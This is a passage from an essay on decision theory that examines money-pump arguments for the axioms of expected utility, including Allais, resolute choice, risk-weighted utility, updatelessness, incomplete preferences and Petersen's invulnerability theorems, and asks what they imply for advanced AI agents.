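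Maximising expected money may work badly even over many bets. Suppose that each bet either raises a player's wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%, with equal probability. The expected gain is 5% per bet, so players who start with $100 have about $13,000 on average after 100 bets. But a player who wins 50 times and loses 50 times has 100 × (1.5 × 0.6)⁵⁰ dollars, which is about 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players account for the high average. The essay *On The Independence Axiom*, which draws on the work of the physicist Ole Peters, argues that an agent facing bets like these should maximise the long-run growth rate of its wealth, which amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of its wealth. The essay treats this as a departure from expected utility theory, because the right function depends on the kind of bet. For any one kind of bet, though, such an agent still maximises expected utility.

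The essay also points out that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities come from an agent's choices between gambles, so they already include its attitude to risk. They needn't match how much the agent values each outcome when no gamble is involved. The case for maximising expected utility in a single choice therefore has to rest on the axioms, rather than on the intuition that an agent should average how much it values the possible results.

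Money pumps are the main defence of the axioms, and *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) covers them most thoroughly. The pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all rely on completeness, so we assume for now that the agent can rank every pair of options, even if only as equals.

### Transitivity

Gustafsson begins with an example from 1955. A university dean has three contracts to offer a candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank matters more to her than $500 a year. But she prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the difference in rank. The dean can therefore lead her in a circle, like the diner with the pizza slices. She swaps A for C, C for B and B for A, pays $20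 each time, and ends up with her original contract and $60 less.

A candidate who knows what the dean will offer can avoid this by reasoning backwards. If she held B, she would pay to swap it for A, so accepting the second trade, from C to B, would mean ending up with A and paying for all three trades. She prefers to stop at C. She would rather have C for $20 than keep A, so she accepts the first trade and refuses the second.

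Gustafsson's answer is to put the payment first. The dean now tells the candidate, who again holds A, that for $20 he will leave her alone. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if she refuses that too, he will offer to swap A for C at no charge. She reasons backwards again:

- At the last offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A.
- At the offer before it, refusing B would therefore lead to C. She prefers B to C, so she would take B.
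- At the start, refusing to pay would therefore lead to B. She prefers A to B by more than $20, so she pays.

She has paid $20 for a contract that she already held and could have kept by refusing every offer. She paid because of the same foresight that protected her from the original pump.

The order of the offers also avoids a problem with some earlier pumps, in which the agent had to predict what it would do after it had already made an irrational choice. It is hard to see why the agent should trust itself at that point. Here, each choice that the reasoning recommends ends the offers immediately. Gustafsson shows that the argument then requires only that the agent stay rational, and trust itself to do so, as long as it has made no mistakes.

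Gustafsson agrees that paying is sensible given the candidate's preferences. She could arguably never have kept A for free, because she knew she would accept a later offer and couldn't stop her future self from doing so. But her cyclic preferences are the only reason she can't rely on herself to refuse, and he calls those preferences irrational. She could escape the cycle by describing the outcomes more finely, for example by treating "A, when I could have had it for less" as different from A. But without some limit on such descriptions, any behaviour would count as consistent.

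Preferences can violate transitivity without forming a cycle. Suppose someone can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, but can taste that three lumps are sweeter than one, and likes that better. If taste is all that matters to him, he is indifferent between one and two and between two and three, but prefers three to one. Small charges turn this into a cycle. Suppose one lump is free, two cost a cent and three cost two cents. He now prefers one lump to two, and two to three, because each pair tastes the same to him and the smaller amount is cheaper. He still prefers three lumps to one if the better taste is worth more than two cents to him, so the dean's method works on him too.

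This step assumes that a cent is enough to break a tie. If it isn't, the apparent tie is a preferential gap, and the argument then depends on the defence of completeness.

### Independence and the Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. It involves two choices, one between 1A and 1B and another between 2A and 2B. The table shows the prize each option gives in each of three events, with the probability of each event at the top.

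| Option | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| 2A | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| 2B | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people choose 1A, because they don't want to risk losing a certain million, and then choose 2B, because they will probably get nothing either way and the larger prize is only slightly less likely. No utility function fits both choices. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring 1A to 1B requires

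u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1), and so 0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5).

Preferring 2B to 2A requires

0.90u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), and so 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1).

The table shows why these two results contradict each other. Within each pair, the 89% column is the same for both options, so independence requires the agent to ignore it. With that column removed, the two choices are identical.

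They can also be recast as choices that unfold over time. Imagine a draw from 100 tickets. Eighty-nine of them pay $1 million in the first version of the draw and nothing in the second. Anyone who draws one of the other 11 chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, an agent with the common preferences plans to take the certain million in the first version and to gamble in the second. But once it has drawn one of the 11 tickets, it faces the same choice in both versions, so whichever option it prefers at that point, it breaks its plan for one of them.

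On Arbital, Yudkowsky uses rounder odds to show how an agent that changes its plan can lose money. If the agent wins a coin toss, it gets a certain $1 million when a switch is set to A, or a 90% chance of $5 million when the switch is set to B. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, the agent pays a penny to move it to B, because it prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If it wins the toss, it now prefers the certain $1 million, so it pays another penny to move the switch back to A and has spent two pennies to leave the switch where it started.

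That pump wouldn't catch an agent with foresight, which would see no point in paying for a setting that it was going to reverse. The ticket argument has a gap as well, because an agent that was exactly indifferent between the certain million and the gamble could keep both of its plans. Gustafsson has a cleverer pump that avoids both problems. A fair coin decides which of the two disliked options the agent will hold, 2A on heads or 1B on tails. After the toss, an exploiter will offer to exchange it for the option the agent likes better, 2B or 1A, for a small fee, say $2. The agent would accept either exchange. But before the toss, its overall chances are the same whether or not it exchanges:

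- If it keeps what the coin gives it, it has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing.
- If it exchanges after the toss, it has the same chances of the same prizes, but pays $2.

So when the exploiter proposes in advance to cancel the later offers for $1, an agent with foresight pays, even though it could have kept the dollar by refusing every offer.

The same device works when the odds are unknown. In a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 if the ball is red than if it is black, but would rather win if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow, because they like to know their chances. If a coin toss decides which of the two disliked bets they hold, their chance of winning is exactly a half whatever the colour of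 the ball. The same is true if the toss decides between the two bets they like. After the toss, they would still pay to exchange the disliked bet they hold for the one they prefer to it, so they too would pay a smaller sum in advance to avoid being offered the exchange.

### Sticking to the plan

In all of these pumps, the agent decides at each point by looking only at what is still possible. *On The Independence Axiom* presents a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond that an agent must satisfy independence if it carries out the plans it makes and its choice at each stage depends only on the options still ahead of it. But an agent that drops the second condition can violate independence without ever paying to change its mind, because it keeps to its original plan.

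The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this idea in 1990 under the name "resolute choice". A resolute agent considers every way events could unfold, picks the plan it likes best, and follows it even if another option would be more attractive at a later stage considered on its own. In Gustafsson's coin-toss pump, it would plan to keep whatever it got from the toss, so it would refuse the exchange and pay nothing.

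*On The Independence Axiom* is wrong to claim that an agent who predicts its own later choices and plans around them is also immune to money pumps. Such an agent is the one that pays the dollar in advance. To be immune, it must be able to commit itself as well as predict its choices.

Gustafsson argues that commitment only looks attractive until someone explains how it works. Take an agent that planned to keep 1B and now has the chance to exchange it for 1A, which it prefers:

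- It could keep 1B against its own preference. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because its preferences are supposed to include everything it cares about.
- It could change its preferences when it adopts the plan. But if an agent has to give up its preferences to avoid exploitation, that counts against the preferences.
- It could make itself unable to accept the exchange, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. But this is an additional option that the original problem didn't contain, and if it costs enough the agent won't take it.
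- It could care about keeping to plans for its own sake. Gustafsson doubts that this is rational either, since its reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply.

These are good objections to the claim that a perfectly rational agent could violate independence, but they have less force as predictions of what a capable AI will do. Bales notes that philosophers have mostly studied money pumps to find out whether certain preferences are irrational, and that their results might not carry over to predictions about AI, although he finds it plausible that they do. One reason to doubt this for independence is that a developer can write a program that works out a complete plan at the start and then follows it. Gustafsson might call the program irrational, but it would not lose money to a money pump. Its disadvantages are practical, since it must remember possibilities that are no longer open and its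 plan has to cover whatever might happen.

### Risk-weighted utility

Agents can violate independence and still follow a precise rule, such as the one the philosopher Lara Buchak proposes in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In expected utility theory, an agent can be cautious only if each additional gain adds less utility than the one before. Buchak thinks an agent can also reasonably care about how a gamble's possible results are spread out, and give more weight to the worse ones.

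The rule arranges the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The risk-weighted expected utility of the gamble is

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which is the least it can get. For each step up to a better outcome, it adds the improvement in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. The function r describes the agent's attitude to risk and rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, and a 50% chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of that improvement's utility.

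With r(p) = p², the rule permits the Allais choices. Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2:

- 1A is certain, so its value is 1.
- 1B gives at least $1 million with probability 0.99 and $5 million with probability 0.10, so its value is 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.
- 2A has a value of 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.
- 2B has a value of 0.10² × 2 = 0.02.

The agent therefore picks 1A and 2B. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would pick 1B and 2B, because 1B has an expected utility of 1.09 against 1 for 1A, and 2B has 0.20 against 0.11 for 2A.

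The formula also shows that Buchak's agent would break the plan it made in the version where the other 89 tickets pay $1 million. It had planned to take the certain million if it drew one of the 11 tickets. But once it draws one, the 10/11 chance of $5 million is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and the million is still worth 1, so it gambles. This seems backwards, because before the draw it rejected the gamble to avoid a 1 in 100 chance of getting nothing, its only such risk, and after the draw it accepts a 1 in 11 chance.

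Defenders of the Allais choices can reply that an agent should judge its situation as a whole. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that the 89% chance of $1 million in the first pair acts as a floor under the agent's prospects, and that replacing it with nothing changes what the other parts of the gamble mean. On Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts that a feeling of certainty can be worth something, but doubts that a minute of it should decide what happens to millions of dollars. He advises comparing how much the first $1 million would improve one's life with how much the next $4 million would. At Allais's odds, an expected utility maximiser should choose the riskier option both times if the extra $4 million is worth more than a tenth as much as the first million, and the safer option both times if it is worth less.

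Buchak's theory shows that an agent can violate independence and still rank all its options as precisely as any expected utility maximiser, without ever choosing a gamble when another available one gives a higher chance of doing well at every level. The theory doesn't show that independence is a mistake. A machine could use Buchak's formula as easily as the expected utility formula, but it couldn't both reapply Buchak's formula at every stage and always keep to its plans.

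### Agents that choose whole policies

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of ideal agents, has a more radical objection to independence. In Yudkowsky's switch example, the agent pays the second penny after it sees the coin. It has then updated, meaning it has dropped the possibility that the coin landed the other way and judges its options by the possibilities that remain. Garrabrant says every argument for utility he knows of assumes that agents update. He thinks a reflectively stable agent, one that would not want to change how it makes decisions, would not update. Such an agent would be "updateless", choosing a policy for all the situations it might meet and continuing to care about the possible worlds in which things went differently.

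A standard thought experiment illustrates why updating might be unstable. A very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $50. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $1 million, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $50. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $50 = $499,975, and refusing is worth nothing. An agent that expected this offer and could rewrite its own software would program itself to pay.

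In another of Garrabrant's examples, the agent is a married couple. Alice would like to move to Atlanta and Bob to Boston, and Bob's preference is stronger. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, where he would love to live. If California were not a possibility, the couple would choose Boston. But they plan to go to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't, because the plan already favors Bob by giving him an 80% chance of California. When the offer falls through, they go to Atlanta and wouldn't pay to switch to Boston.

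One rule that produces this behaviour multiplies Alice's expected utility by Bob's. Suppose that Atlanta, Boston and California are worth 3, 1 and 1 to Alice, and 1, 4 and 10 to Bob. Atlanta scores 3 × 1 = 3 and Boston scores 1 × 4 = 4, so Boston wins. Now suppose there is an 80% chance of California, and the couple is choosing a fallback. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice's expected utility is 1.4 and Bob's is 8.2, for a score of 11.48. With Boston, they are 1 and 8.8, for a score of 8.8, so Atlanta wins. Adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed the couple's preference, which violates independence.

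The best reply is that an agent can be updateless without violating independence. The case for paying the predictor was itself an expected value calculation, applied to policies instead of single acts. Decision theorists usually state updateless theories as rules for picking the policy with the highest expected utility. The predictor example doesn't violate independence either, because the axiom concerns adding the *same* third thing to both options, whereas what the agent gets on tails depends on whether it would pay on heads.

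Alice and Bob break the axiom if the outcomes are only cities, but they evidently care about fairness too. In a similar example, a mother with one treat and two children prefers tossing a coin to simply giving the treat to either child. Gustafsson answers this example by counting fairness as part of the outcome, so a treat that a child wins fairly is a different outcome from one that the mother just hands over.

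So Garrabrant's objection removes an argument for independence, much as resolute choice does, but it gives most agents no reason to violate the axiom. Nor does it establish his stronger claim that utility theory is a mistake. He doesn't expect trained AI systems to be updateless at first, but he thinks systems that can inspect and modify themselves might quickly become so. He also thinks the arguments people use to predict that such systems would acquire utility functions support the prediction that they would become updateless equally well. That is a fair challenge to Omohundro's forecast, which relies on AI systems repairing their own weaknesses.

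*Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, a blog post, explains that fairness also creates a more general problem for money pumps. A money pump needs the same outcome to appear at several points in a tree of choices. If an agent cares about fairness, integrity or how it came to be where it is, the outcomes include some of their own history, and the tree may be impossible to build. The post suggests testing rules of choice on an agent that cares only about money, for which the trees are easy to build. If a rule makes this agent lose money it could have kept, the rule is a bad way to pursue money and so can't be the right rule for agents in general. Expected utility passes the test and is plausibly the simplest rule that does. This is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof, and it still depends on the money pumps working against agents that can commit themselves.

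### Continuity

Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one, and prefers one candy bar to sudden death. Continuity requires that some gamble between two candy bars and death be exactly as good to him as one candy bar. But he won't accept any chance of death, however small, to get a second candy bar, so he prefers one candy bar to every such gamble.

He would then pay a fixed price to remove ever smaller risks. Suppose he holds a ticket that gives him a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C, and someone offers him A for certain in exchange for the ticket and a penny. He prefers A minus a penny to B, because a second candy bar is worth more than a penny to him. He prefers B to the ticket, because the ticket includes a risk of C. By transitivity, he prefers A minus a penny to the ticket, so he pays. This reasoning doesn't depend on the size of the risk, so he would pay the same penny to remove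 a risk of one in a trillion.

Bales calls this "quasi-exploitation" because the agent doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss. The professor in the dean's office paid for a contract that she could certainly have kept for free, whereas this agent pays a penny to remove a real chance of C, the outcome it most wants to avoid. So Bales's Exploitability premise, which requires a money pump for every axiom, lacks support in the case of continuity.

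Gustafsson agrees that an agent can violate continuity without being exploitable for a sure loss, and he describes his own argument for continuity as almost a money-pump argument. His example is an agent that makes the worst outcome as unlikely as possible, breaks ties by looking at the next worst, and so on. This rule satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity. To condemn such agents, Gustafsson needs an extra principle that forbids an agent to pay an exploiter a fixed amount when it is arbitrarily likely that the payment will make no other difference to what the agent gets. He admits that this principle may be less plausible than the one behind ordinary money pumps, but still finds it compelling.

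Gustafsson's argument also covers the opposite kind of agent, one that would pay a fixed price for an arbitrarily small chance of something wonderful. If that agent values the wonderful outcome infinitely more than the alternative, it should presumably be willing to pay any finite price for the tiniest increase in its chances. Gustafsson thinks this seems fanatical, but he concedes in a note that infinite differences in value may be what would justify it. His argument therefore works best against agents whose preferences contain no infinite differences, and those agents are the least likely to violate continuity.

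Bales gives an example of an AI whose preferences might violate continuity. Its designers want it to promote wellbeing, and it counts suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It might then treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay some fixed amount to remove any chance of it, however small. A swindler could try to exploit this by promising the AI something of infinite value for £100. But the AI would have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether there was a better way to spend £100 on the same goal, which there probably would be. So competition wouldn't necessarily force it to obey continuity.

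An agent that violates only continuity can still use numbers, but it needs more than one for each outcome. In a lexical utility function, each outcome has a list of utilities in order of priority. The agent compares gambles by the expected value of the first number and uses later numbers only to break exact ties. In the candy example, let A be (0, 2), B be (0, 1) and C be (−1, 0). A gamble with a 99% chance of A and a 1% chance of C has the expected list (−0.01, 1.98). The agent prefers B because 0 is greater than −0.01. If two gambles carry the same 1% risk of C, the first numbers tie, and the agent picks the gamble with more candy. Mathematicians developed such models in the early 1950s, and Bales suggests dropping continuity and using them as one way to rescue a version of the coherence argument.

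In practice, though, exact ties would hardly ever occur. Walking to the shop slightly changes a person's chance of sudden death, and so does staying at home. An agent with this lexical function would always choose whichever was safer, so candy would hardly ever affect what it did. It would behave almost exactly like an ordinary expected utility maximiser that cared only about survival.

An ordinary utility function can also closely approximate a lexical one. Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 2 to A, 0.01 to a penny and minus one billion to C. This agent satisfies continuity, yet it will pay a penny to remove any risk of C greater than about one in 100 billion. No experiment with larger risks could distinguish it from the agent that would pay to remove any risk at all. This is a good reason to take seriously Bales's suggestion that we keep continuity as a simplifying assumption in models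 of advanced AI, without claiming that money pumps force agents to satisfy it.

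## Whether good decisions require ranking every pair of options

Completeness is the axiom that an agent can rank any two options, if only as equals. A utility function ranks every pair of options, so no single function can represent an agent whose ranking has gaps. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes, Gustafsson argues for completeness first and then uses it to derive the other three axioms, so if the first argument doesn't apply to an agent, the others may not either. The economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes this remark and then does without the axiom.

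### Indifference and preferential gaps

Agents can seem to satisfy completeness automatically, because an agent that has to choose between two options will take one of them. If it always takes the same one, it prefers that one, and if its choice varies, it is presumably indifferent.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that this overlooks a second way of lacking a preference, which he distinguishes from indifference by slightly improving one option. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of $10 will always take the one that gets an extra dollar. But someone with no preference between a career as an accountant and a career as a musician may still have none after the accountant's salary goes up by a dollar. This is a preferential gap, a lack of preference that persists when one option gets slightly better. In the notation of the axioms, an indifferent agent has both A ≽ B and B ≽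 A, and an agent with a gap has neither.

We can't treat a gap as a tie. If we did, the accounting career would have the same utility as the musical career, and so would the accounting career with slightly more pay. The two versions of the accounting career would then have equal utility, although the agent prefers the one with more pay.

Some gaps in an agent's ranking exist only because it hasn't yet worked out what it prefers, and any machine with limited computing time will have gaps like these. The harder question is whether an agent could make good decisions with gaps that no amount of thought would close.

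### Several utility functions instead of one

Thornley suggests thinking of such an agent as having an imprecise exchange rate between the things it cares about. Suppose that someone choosing a career cares about love of the work and about money, and scores each career on both. They are sure that love of the work deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight, but nothing settles where in that range it falls. The extremes of the range give two utility functions:

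u₁ = 0.4 × love + 0.6 × money

u₂ = 0.6 × love + 0.4 × money

The table adds A−, the accounting career with slightly less pay.

| Career | Love | Money | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A− | 0 | 9 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| A | 0 | 10 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| A+ | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

The agent prefers one career to another if and only if the first scores at least as high on both functions and higher on at least one. So it prefers A+ to A, and A to A−. But u₁ ranks all three accounting careers above B, and u₂ ranks all three below it, so there is a gap between B and each of them. The gap disappears if the money score rises above 15, where accounting scores higher than music on both functions, or falls below about 6.7, where music scores higher on both.

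The same idea works for gambles, where the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's on every function in its set. Mathematicians have proved representation theorems that derive such a set from an agent's incomplete preferences. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* proves a recent one, in which the set is in general infinite. So an agent that lacks a single utility function can still have a set of them. A programmer could write several functions into its software and edit them, as with the backgammon program's single function.

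There is also a practical case for letting AI systems represent gaps in *human* preferences. Developers often train language models on people's forced choices between pairs of answers. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a person who must choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the AI, because she may choose differently when she sees the same pair again. In the kind of model they use, an AI has less reason to defer to a person if it considers her irrational and is too certain of what she wants. They conclude that the AI has to stop assuming her preferences are complete. This is a good point about how an AI should model people, but it doesn't show that the AI's own preferences could have gaps without harming it.

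### A pump that permits a loss

The money pump for completeness, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997 and Gustafsson later took up, is supposed to show that gaps in an agent's preferences do cause harm. An agent holds A. Someone offers to swap it for B, and then to swap B for A−, which the agent likes less than A. The agent has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−, so it may accept both swaps. Accepting both is a dominated strategy, because the agent ends up with A− when it could have kept A. An agent that tossed a coin over each offer would do this one time in four.

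But the agent could refuse either swap without going against its preferences. The candidate with circular preferences in the dean's office, by contrast, paid because each alternative led to something she liked less. Decision theorists call a pump that the agent can refuse in this way non-forcing. Bales's Exploitability premise requires that an agent with a gap *will* suffer a guaranteed loss, but a non-forcing pump shows only that it *may* suffer one.

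### The missing theorem

Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems" as proof that any agent that doesn't behave as an expected utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Thornley went through these theorems and concluded that none of them proves this.

- Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Savage's theorem and a similar one by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey connect expected utility to axioms about preferences. They have nothing to do with dominated strategies.
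- Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they are about beliefs. If an agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, someone can sell it a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. This puts no limit on what the agent prefers. Cox's theorem is likewise only about beliefs.
- The complete class theorem comes closest. A policy for responding to observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities, none of them zero. But the theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

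In 2007, Omohundro tried to show that an agent without vulnerabilities must maximize expected utility. Thornley replies that Omohundro left out completeness, and so assumed that an agent whose preferences contain no cycles must rank every pair of options.

Thornley is right about the theorems, and the mistake matters because people tend to treat a theorem as the end of a discussion. But Thornley's point doesn't refute every coherence argument. Bales's version combines von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem with a separate money pump for each axiom, and it doesn't depend on the money pumps being theorems. They are arguments with assumptions, and the one for completeness assumes that an agent with gaps in its preferences has no good way to avoid the loss.

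### Never settling for less than one turned down

Thornley proposes a simple way to avoid it. The agent never chooses an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that gave up A for B would then refuse to swap B for A−, because it likes A− less than A. It could still choose A− over B in another situation where A had never been available.

Following this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose it has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C, and the policy rules out B because B is worse than A. The agent must then take C, which would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. By transitivity, C would then be worse than A too. But the agent would have foreseen that both options were worse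 than A, and would have kept A.

This makes the policy much easier to defend than resolute choice was in the case of independence. Resolute choice required an agent to keep to its plan even when that meant turning down something it preferred at the time, which Gustafsson considers irrational. Under this policy, the agent's history only settles choices that its preferences leave open. An agent that would otherwise choose at random loses nothing by consulting its memory, which is a reply to the possible objection that a rational agent should look only at what lies ahead. The agent does, however, need a memory to keep track of what it has turned down.

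If the agent doesn't know which trades are coming, it can still end up with less than it could have had. The same is true of an agent with complete preferences, and in both cases the cause is the agent's lack of information about future trades.

### David and John order a pizza

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, once argued that a system with gaps could do perfectly well, and that we could think of it as a committee of utility maximisers, each with a veto. He later changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that such a system has a reason to fill in its gaps. Their example is a committee of two, David and John, who have to share a pizza and have these utilities:

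| Person | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David start with one pizza and get a few random chances to swap it for another. They accept a swap only if both prefer the new pizza. John therefore vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. As a result, they can get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni.

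Before the offers begin, John and David could sign a contract. John would give up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy with some probability, and David would give up his veto on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni with some other probability. They would choose these probabilities so that the chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same.

Suppose the contract moves 10 percentage points of probability from mushroom to anchovy, and another 10 from anchovy to pepperoni. David gains 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.2 from the first shift and loses 0.1 × (3 − 2) = 0.1 from the second. John loses 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 0.1 from the first and gains 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.2 from the second. Each gains 0.1 overall. The chance of anchovy hasn't changed, so the contract replaces a 10% chance of mushroom with a 10% chance of pepperoni.

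For the contract to work, the probability it moves into anchovy has to balance the probability it moves out. If it moved 10 points in but 30 points out, John would gain 0.5 and David would lose 0.1, so David wouldn't sign. Wentworth and Lorell show that a balance always exists. The chance of anchovy rises smoothly as John gives up his veto more often, and falls smoothly as David gives up his. If giving up both vetoes entirely would make anchovy more likely than before, John can keep his veto some of the time. If it would make anchovy less likely, David can keep his some of the time.

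They claim that this works whenever a system prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option. They prove that if no such trio exists, a utility function can represent the system's preferences. They conclude that a system can avoid dominated strategies only by becoming a utility maximiser.

Even if the argument works, it shows only that the system has a complete ranking of toppings. Wentworth and Lorell build their utility function by sorting the toppings into groups and numbering the groups in order. Showing that the system maximises expected utility when it chooses between gambles would still require the other axioms.

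### Short sight and foresight

Thornley's main answer is that the argument covers only one way of choosing. David and John decide whether to veto each swap by considering only the pizza on offer, not what they might later swap it for. An agent that looks ahead can instead rule out any sequence of trades if another available sequence does at least as well on all the agent's utility functions and better on at least one, then pick arbitrarily among the rest. Thornley calls this the Caprice Rule, after a similar rule from the philosopher Brian Weatherson.

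Suppose David and John have mushroom and know that they will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni. Making both swaps would get them pepperoni, which they both prefer to mushroom, so the rule forbids keeping the mushroom. They can stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni, because David prefers one and John the other, and the contract cannot improve on either choice. They still do not rank mushroom against anchovy, so if those were the only options, they could pick either.

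Wentworth and Lorell point out that the pair in their own example are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign, which is a weakness of the example. Thornley builds on this point, arguing that the Caprice Rule protects an agent that sees which trades are coming, while an agent that doesn't see them never finds out what it missed and so has no reason to change its preferences.

Wentworth responds that real agents are usually somewhere in between, thinking about the future without knowing exactly which offers it will bring, and that small decision trees hide this. Thornley replies that an agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose the accountant can swap A for B, with a 50% chance of a later offer to swap B for A+, and would accept that offer 20% of the time. The first swap then amounts to a lottery with a 10% chance of A+ and a 90% chance of B. The lottery's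 expected utility is 4.26 on u₁ and 5.84 on u₂, while A's utility is 6 on u₁ and 4 on u₂. Each option is better on one function, so this is another gap, and the accountant can keep A without choosing anything that both functions rank lower.

One might object that keeping A is still a mistake. An agent that swapped, and then always took A+ when it could, would end up with either A+, which is better than A, or B, which is not worse. Why not prefer the plan that can only turn out better or incomparable? Thornley's reply is that this principle leads in a circle. Let B+ and B− be slightly better and worse versions of B, each with a gap between it and every version of A. Then the principle requires all of the following:

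- The agent prefers B to a coin toss that gives B− on heads and A+ on tails, because B is better than B− and incomparable to A+.
- It prefers that toss to A, because A+ is better than A and B− is incomparable to it.
- It prefers A to a toss that gives A− on heads and B+ on tails, because A is better than A− and incomparable to B+.
- It prefers this last toss to B, because B+ is better than B and A− is incomparable to it.

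An agent that followed the principle and had transitive preferences would therefore prefer B to B. So although the principle sounds natural, it is not a safe basis for criticising agents with gaps in their preferences.

The pizza argument is stronger when someone other than the agent draws up the contract. A far-sighted designer, or a training process, might settle a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance, a case Wentworth and Lorell also have in mind. Thornley accepts that filling in preference gaps can then help, but only if the designer expects some situations more than others. Suppose the agent sees only a choice between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would lead to a later chance of A+, and half the time, choosing A would lead to a later chance of B+. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing out on A+ or B+ is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever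 p is. If the first situation instead has a 60% chance, the designer can cut the risk to 40% by making the agent always choose B. Giving the agent foresight would remove the risk.

Thornley concedes one weakness. Agents usually have a reason to protect their preferences, because an agent that came to prefer something else would stop pursuing what it wants now. An agent with a gap between A and B has no such reason to protect the gap. If it came to prefer A, it would always choose A, and it doesn't currently object to that. So a capable agent might let its gaps close even if nothing pushes it to fill them.

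### Petersen's theorems

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) develops the defence of gaps into a set of theorems. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain even when its preferences allow this. The second condition covers non-forcing pumps like the one with A, B and A−.

Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans still open to it. It strikes out any plan that is worse than another, then any plan exactly as good as one it has struck out, and so on. It may then pick any remaining plan that it did not earlier rank below an alternative. This last condition only breaks ties between acceptable plans, so the rule never requires the agent to choose something it likes less.

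The theorems need only a weak assumption about the agent's preferences, that they contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. Petersen proves that, under this assumption, the rule makes an agent invulnerable if it plans by reasoning backwards, even when it is uncertain about what will happen. The rule also makes a simpler agent invulnerable, one that picks the best-looking plan afresh at every step, provided the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Resolute agents are invulnerable almost by definition. The results hold for decision trees of any finite size, which answers part of Wentworth's complaint about small trees.

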